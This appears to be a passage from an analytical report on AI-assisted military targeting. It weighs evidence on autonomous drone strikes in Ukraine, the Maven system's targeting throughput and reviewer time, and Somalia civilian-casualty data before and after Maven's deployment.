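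A claim from Ukraine is more specific but has even less evidence behind it. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a drone developer, said in 2026 that Ukrainian forces had tested ten drones near the town of Chasiv Yar in about mid-2024. The drones reportedly cut their radio links, searched for targets and killed Russian soldiers without a human taking part in the final decision. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) notes that Kyiv has not confirmed the test and officially does not field weapons that select and attack targets without people. The claim is plausible, since the necessary software and computers existed by 2024, but its only source is one man in the industry. Drones that cut their links also leave no operator's log or video feed to confirm it.

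### The petrol station in Zaporizhzhia

The best-documented case so far is from 6 July 2026, when a small Russian Molniya drone exploded near a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed three civilians. Kramer (2026), in *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*, reported for the New York Times that people had programmed the drone to fly to the petrol station, where it would choose its exact target, probably propane tanks. Bondar called the strike the first documented case of a Russian drone with such a system killing civilians.

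Ukrainian investigators examined wreckage from this attack and others in the city. They found cameras and Nvidia Jetson Orin modules, minicomputers that cost a few hundred dollars, but no antennas. The drone flew in a group of about six, none of which was transmitting. Officials said the module was not encrypted, so they could see stored images of the terrain and code listing the kinds of object the drone was trained to attack. Reporters photographed the modules in two other drones, and Nvidia confirmed the model. Meduza points out that the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people does not appear in the Times article.

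This is good evidence that nobody was steering the drone by radio, but weaker evidence that the drone chose a target, because a drone that only followed landmarks to fixed coordinates would also need a camera and a computer, and no antenna. The stronger evidence of a choice is the list of target types in the code, which only Ukrainian officials have described. Even that list shows only what the drone could do, not what it did on 6 July. A log of the objects it detected in its last seconds would be better evidence of what it did, but no such log is public.

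The drone failed to get around a building near the petrol station and exploded there, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026). As far as anyone knows, the deaths were not caused by a recognition error. If everything had worked, the drone would have hit a propane tank at the petrol station, which was in a city, and might have killed more people. The people who programmed the flight made the main decision, which was to attack a civilian site, and a better classifier would only have made that attack more precise.

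### Counting autonomous attacks

Bondar's think tank, CSIS, had already described another weapon in similar terms. Its report *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* concludes that Russia has "likely" fielded a fully autonomous drone, the V2U, and kept using it despite civilian casualties. Perhaps those casualties were injuries rather than deaths, or the evidence about how the drones chose their targets was weaker than in Zaporizhzhia. The report draws on Ukrainian analysis of captured V2Us, which lacked the parts needed for remote control, and on how the drones behaved in the air, where they seemed to recognise one another by their markings. It also uses Russian Telegram channels and interviews with Ukrainian soldiers. This evidence goes beyond a developer's own claims, but much of it comes from one side of the war.

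Vague terms make counting harder. Kryzhanivska (2026), in *Ukraine Drone Brief*, reports that drones with an "autonomous guidance system" struck Kyiv on 2 December. The phrase covers both drones that navigate to a fixed address without satellites and drones that look for a target when they arrive, and she notes that Russia has designs of both kinds. Residents could not tell which kind had struck without wreckage and readable software. The best wreckage comes from drones that failed to explode, so investigators learn least about successful attacks.

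The New York Times has reported that both sides have used a limited number of fully autonomous attack drones, while most AI drones still need a person to confirm the target. Outsiders cannot determine how many drones "limited" means. According to La Nación's *Rusia prueba en Ucrania drones con IA*, Ukraine's former defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov said Ukraine had tested a fully autonomous system in Crimea for several months, against fuel depots and military equipment, without civilian casualties. These tests are as hard to check as Russia's, because independent investigators can hardly visit sites in Russian-occupied Crimea and Ukraine has published no record of what the drones detected and passed over.

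## Campaign records and users' accounts of pace, review and civilian harm

The wreckage of one drone may show whether it could choose a target, but researchers need the records of whole campaigns and the accounts of people who worked through the target lists to learn what happens when software helps to choose thousands of targets. In the campaigns below, people still approved the strikes, at least formally, so the software was decision support.

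### Processed, recommended and struck

Published figures mix up the numbers of targets processed, recommended and struck. A processed target is a detection that software has taken through steps such as locating and labelling. A recommended target is one that the software has submitted to a person for approval, and forces may or may not strike it.

Maven could process around 1,000 targets a day before the Pentagon added language models and 5,000 with them, according to Manson's account in GZERO Media. The Ukrainian site Hvylya, drawing on an extract from her book, attributes the same figures to officials at the NGA, the agency that runs Maven's image analysis. But it says American forces went from "hitting" under 100 targets a day to 1,000 and then 5,000. The strike totals from Iran do not fit that wording. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites a White House count of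 more than 13,000 targets struck in 38 days, an average of about 340 a day.

The figure of 5,000 targets may be an estimate of what the system can handle in a day under good conditions, rather than a count. CSIS cites an anonymous NGA official who credited computer vision with a tenfold gain in targeting speed and language models with a further fivefold gain. Multiplying 100 targets by ten and then by five gives 5,000.

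Figures for recommended targets are rarer. *Point, click, destroy*, a review of Manson's *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine*, reports that Maven found more than 260 potential targets for Ukraine on one day in 2022. Manson explains in the book that American staff called what they passed on "points of information" to stay just short of the legal definition of a target (Bateman and Manson, 2026).

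American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours against Iran, which CSIS calls ten times what was possible before the Maven Smart System. But Manson told Tech Policy Press that the number "doesn't have to be because of AI". Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, said in a clip broadcast in Democracy Now!'s *The AI War on Iran* that 50 to 100 people spent six months planning about 1,000 targets for the 2003 Iraq war. Staff without AI could therefore prepare a list that long given enough time, and the software probably affected the speed of planning more than the length of the list. After three weeks the Iran campaign settled at 300 to 500 targets a day, according to a CSIS estimate in Al-Monitor (2026), so something other than processing speed was probably limiting the pace by then.

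### Twenty people instead of two thousand

The best-known staffing figure comes from Probasco, who reports that the 18th Airborne Corps matched the performance of the 2003 war's cell for urgent targets with roughly 20 people instead of more than 2,000. The corps did this against practice targets in the Scarlet Dragon exercises. An exercise can test how fast a team moves from detection to firing, but it has no real civilians nearby and no enemy trying to hide. General Michael Kurilla, who championed the project, judged its progress by the efficiency of targeting, a sensible goal for a commander but one a team can meet without making fewer wrong identifications.

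Sankar claimed a much larger gain, saying that one person had done the equivalent work for twice as many targets in two weeks. By his figures, 1,000 targets took 1,300 to 2,600 person-weeks in 2003 and take one now. That is a saving of more than a thousandfold, compared with the hundredfold saving implied by Probasco's figures. The baselines differ, because Probasco's is a cell that handles urgent targets as they appear during the fighting, while Sankar's is a group of planners who prepared a list beforehand. Sankar also works for the company that sells the software.

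### How long a reviewer has

The average time available to review a target follows from simple arithmetic:

Review time per target = reviewers × working minutes ÷ targets

The number of people who reviewed targets for the Iran campaign is not public, so the staffing levels in this table are illustrative. Its figures are based on the assumptions that each reviewer works ten hours (600 minutes) a day and that one person reviews each target.

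| Reviewers | 400 targets a day | 1,000 targets a day | 5,000 targets a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7.5 minutes | 3 minutes | 36 seconds |
| 20 | 30 minutes | 12 minutes | 2 minutes 24 seconds |
| 100 | 2.5 hours | 1 hour | 12 minutes |

If an analyst, an imagery specialist, a lawyer and a commander must all review every target, they have an average of three minutes each from the 12 minutes in the middle of the table. A shortage of one kind of specialist may limit review the most. If only two of the 20 reviewers are lawyers, each of 1,000 targets gets 72 seconds of legal review, however many analysts there are.

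The number of strikes in a day is also a poor guide to how many targets staff reviewed that day. If 20 people had spread the review of the first 1,000 Iranian targets over five days, they would have had an hour for each. Targets that appear during the fighting can't be reviewed in advance. Probasco reports that Army leaders hope firing units will eventually make 1,000 "high-quality decisions" an hour, counting both the targets they choose and those they dismiss, which would give a cell of 20 people 72 seconds per decision.

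Reviewers can spend less time on a target without analysing it less. If staff used to spend 97% of their time gathering data, as Maven's first chief has said, they had less than two minutes of each hour for analysis. Twelve minutes with the data already on the screen would give them much more. Reviewers can also spend longer on doubtful targets than on easy ones. If 20 people spend two minutes on each of 900 easy targets, they have 102 minutes left for each of the other 100. But they have to know which 100 are doubtful, and an outdated database entry, like the one for the school in Minab, can look as reliable as any other.

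With an autonomous weapon, nobody reviews individual targets, and the commander spends her time planning the mission. If she takes an hour to choose the area and period for 100 munitions, that averages 36 seconds per munition, but she spends none of it assessing a particular target.

### What users do with the time

The artillery targeter in Manson's book was sceptical of Maven at first, but later came to favour it and found himself clicking "accept, accept, accept". Manson thinks the speed of the process is quietly eroding people's ability to cross-check. The targeter's account is similar to what the Israeli officer B. said about his 20-second checks, though B. described an order to accept the list, while the targeter seems to have gradually formed the habit.

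One man's recollection doesn't show how common this is or that he was wrong to click. The targets may have been good, and someone else may have examined them later.

Other users have resisted the software or fixed it. The special operators who first received Maven disconnected it. When Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the 18th Airborne Corps sent people to help run a targeting cell in Europe, and they found that the algorithms could not handle snow or tanks. Manson says they gathered more satellite images, called companies such as Microsoft to demand something better, and had the algorithms retrained overnight, partly on pictures of the long column of tanks heading for Kyiv. The soldiers Probasco describes did something similar in an exercise when a change in the weather made an algorithm perform worse.

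All of these users noticed that the software was failing in general. A general failure is much easier to notice than one wrong label among hundreds of right ones, because it shows up repeatedly on the same screen. Probasco's team might not have caught a single wrong label, because they were studying how the corps had built the system. People who had helped to build it may also have been more patient with it than a targeter who receives it already built.

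Officials usually answer worries about pace by saying that people stay in charge. "Humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot", Admiral Brad Cooper, head of Central Command, said in a briefing quoted in Democracy Now!'s *Speeding Up the "Kill Chain"*. Nilza Amaral of Chatham House, a London think tank, fears that approval could become a formality, Klare reports. Both could be right, since the person making the final decision may spend only five seconds on it. The BBC asked Louis Mosley, who heads Palantir in the UK and Europe, about commanders under time pressure who tell staff to treat Maven's output as already approved. He replied that this was a question for the company's military customers, according to *ABD, İran savaşında yapay zekayı nasıl kullanıyor, teknolojiyi sunan şirket ne diyor?*, a Turkish text of the interview.

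### Somalia before and after Maven

In December 2017 Maven's software arrived at Baledogle, an airbase in Somalia where American special forces were stationed. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), the Airwars version of Shabibi's investigation for The Intercept, compares American strikes in the two years before that date with those in the two years after. Engineers had first trained Maven's models on thousands of hours of drone footage from Somalia, so the software should have suited the country better than most. Colin Carroll, who was in charge of integrating Maven, told Manson that Somalia was "more of a free-for-all" than better-known American wars.

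Airwars has tracked alleged American strikes in Somalia since 2007, mainly through local reports. The first two rows of the table and the fractions in the last row come from Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), which summarises the investigation. The other figures are calculated from these.

| | Two years before | Two years after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
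| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 | 2.4 times |
| Civilians killed, at minimum | 25 | 79 | 3.2 times |
| Civilian deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 | 1.3 times |
| Strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 | at least 1.4 times |

Most of the increase in deaths came from the increase in strikes. If the average number of civilians killed per strike had not changed, 153 strikes would have killed about 60. The additional strikes therefore account for 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the higher toll per strike accounts for the other 19.

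The rise in the share of harmful strikes is also uncertain. The published fractions are consistent with about 9 harmful strikes out of 64 before and 31 out of 153 after. If the underlying risk had stayed the same, chance would still produce a gap at least that large about a quarter of the time.

### Rules, orders and reporting

The rules for strikes in Somalia changed before the Maven software arrived. Forces had needed near certainty that the target was present and that no civilian would be harmed. In late March 2017 President Trump signed a directive that gave commanders in Africa more freedom to carry out air strikes, The War Horse reports. Donald Bolduc, who led American special operations in Africa at the time, told The Intercept (2020) that the burden of proof for who could be targeted "changed dramatically". The stricter rules therefore applied for about 16 of the 24 months before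 Maven and for none of the 24 months after it. Strikes and civilian deaths would probably have risen even if the software had no effect.

A fairer comparison would start in April 2017, when the new rules were in force but Maven was not yet in Somalia. That would leave only eight months of strikes before the software arrived, probably too few to detect anything but a very large effect. The comparison would also not account for two other changes that Bot Mutiny lists, the authority of lower-ranking officers to approve strikes and the greater use of private contractors.

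Policy seems to have been the main cause of the rise, judging by later strike numbers. President Obama ordered 48 strikes in Somalia in eight years, Trump 63 in 2019 alone and President Biden 51 in four years, according to counts relayed by Common Dreams. Strikes became rarer under Biden even though the US was still using Maven and the system was improving. DeCamp (2026) reports in *US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year* that, with Trump back in office, the official count for the year had reached 104 by 1 December 2026.

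Even so, an analyst should not compare only the harm per strike. One of Maven's purposes was to find more targets. If it succeeded, the software led to some of the extra strikes, and harm per strike does not show how many people those strikes killed.

The number of known deaths also depends on the source. Airwars' archived page *US Forces in Somalia* gives 91 to 167 civilian deaths for incidents with fairly good or confirmed evidence, 244 to 407 for all local allegations, and five that the US military had admitted. The two totals in Shabibi's comparison add up to 104, more than the lower figure of 91 for the whole campaign. His comparison presumably includes weaker reports, or Airwars has since revised its data. If weaker reports became more common after 2017, including them would exaggerate the increase.

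More investigation can also raise the number of civilian deaths recorded. According to The Nation's *Death From Above*, Amnesty International examined just five strikes in one region after the campaign had intensified and found credible evidence of 14 civilian deaths. A similar investigation in earlier years might have found more deaths then too. Official counts, by contrast, may understate civilian deaths. The Intercept (2019) describes a case in which US Africa Command classed one of the dead as a terrorist, although the person apparently had no association with the armed group al-Shabaab. Under looser targeting rules, staff may record more dead civilians as combatants.

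The largest gap is that outsiders do not know which strikes used Maven. If it contributed to 30 of the 153 later strikes and doubled the risk of civilian harm in those, from 14% to 28%, the overall share of harmful strikes would rise only to about 17%. If it halved the risk instead, the share would fall to about 13%. With so few strikes, neither change could be distinguished from chance, so Maven could have had a substantial effect in either direction without it being visible in the Somalia figures. Shabibi accepts that other factors contributed and calls it "nigh impossible" to establish AI's role in a large enough sample. These records are consistent with his narrower claim that there is no evidence that AI reduced harm, but they do not show that it caused harm either.

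According to Axadle's *US Airstrikes in Yemen, Syria, Iraq and Somalia*, a wider study by Arab Reporters for Investigative Journalism also linked the civilian toll to the rules for authorising strikes and to how much civilian harm commanders may accept. The study covered 884 American and coalition air operations in four countries. Night strikes were especially deadly, partly because suspects are easier to find when they are at home with their children.

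### The evidence for greater precision

Palantir told Shabibi that Maven's technology is critical to "the protection of civilians in the case of war". Bot Mutiny reports no figures from the company to support this. The White House said that all 13,000 targets in the Iran campaign were legitimate, while the *New York Times* and others reported the destruction of civilian facilities. The Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on Maven's performance, according to Newsmax.

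*Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm*, a 2022 report by the American research organisation CNA, makes the most careful argument that AI could protect civilians. It draws on a review of thousands of past incidents to identify how civilians were harmed and where software might help. One proposal is an alert when object recognition detects someone new near the target. This seems feasible, since Maven detected the shepherd in a recorded video much sooner than the analyst had. But the report does not measure the effect of such tools in combat. The tools are also meant to identify reasons to hold fire, whereas the throughput figures describe software that finds things to attack.

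Supporters and critics can both be right about precision, because supporters may be counting civilian deaths per strike and critics total civilian deaths. If software cut civilian deaths per strike from 0.4 to 0.3 but helped a commander carry out 200 strikes instead of 100, the total would rise from 40 to 60.

In at least one case, the US military seems to have lost track of how it used its targeting software. Airwars reports that American aircraft struck more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria in February 2024, and that Central Command's chief technology officer, Schuyler Moore, said Maven had helped to identify them. When journalists later investigated the death of Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student, Central Command said it "did not know" about the use of AI in those strikes, according to Newswav's *AI, a dead student, and US airstrikes*. The same article reports that the US military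 eventually found it "more likely than not" that two civilians had died. If Central Command kept no record of which strikes used the software, it can't have checked whether those strikes were more precise than the others.

Official data on harm are also becoming scarcer or arriving late. DeCamp reports that the command for Africa stopped publishing casualty estimates and assessments of civilian harm in 2025. The United States acknowledged killing more than 140 civilians in two strikes in Yemen in 2025, but the report containing this admission became public only in August 2026, according to Airwars' *The U.S. accepts killing more than 140 civilians in just two strikes* (2026).

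### Records that could separate the causes

Maven reached Iraq, Syria and Somalia in the same month, so none of the three can serve as a comparison for another to help separate the effect of the software from that of looser rules. Suppose instead that the rules had loosened in two countries at the same time but only one had received the software. If the share of strikes that harmed civilians rose from 14% to 20% in the country with the software and from 14% to 19% in the other, the software would account for about one of the six percentage points, provided that any other changes had affected both countries equally.

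A better record would log, for each strike, whether software or a person first found the target, how long each reviewer spent on it, and what investigators later learned about the dead. It should also include rejected nominations, because otherwise nobody can tell a careful reviewer who was given a good list from one who accepts everything. The military could then compare strikes with and without the software under the same rules and in the same month. Commanders may use the software mainly for the hardest targets, so even this comparison could mislead unless the military assigned the software to teams at random.

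With autonomous weapons, it would at least be clear which attacks relied on software to select the target, but the deaths could be harder to count. Manson told Bateman that American attempts to put target recognition on drones had so far disappointed, although the software could sometimes recognise a Chinese destroyer. People involved in the work have argued to Manson that weaker recognition would be acceptable in a war at sea, inside an area that civilian ships had been given time to leave, where forces would treat every remaining vessel as hostile. Forces could easily record a fishing boat sunk there as an enemy ship. Airwars learned of many of the deaths in Somalia from neighbours and relatives, but there might be nobody nearby to report deaths in that stretch of sea.
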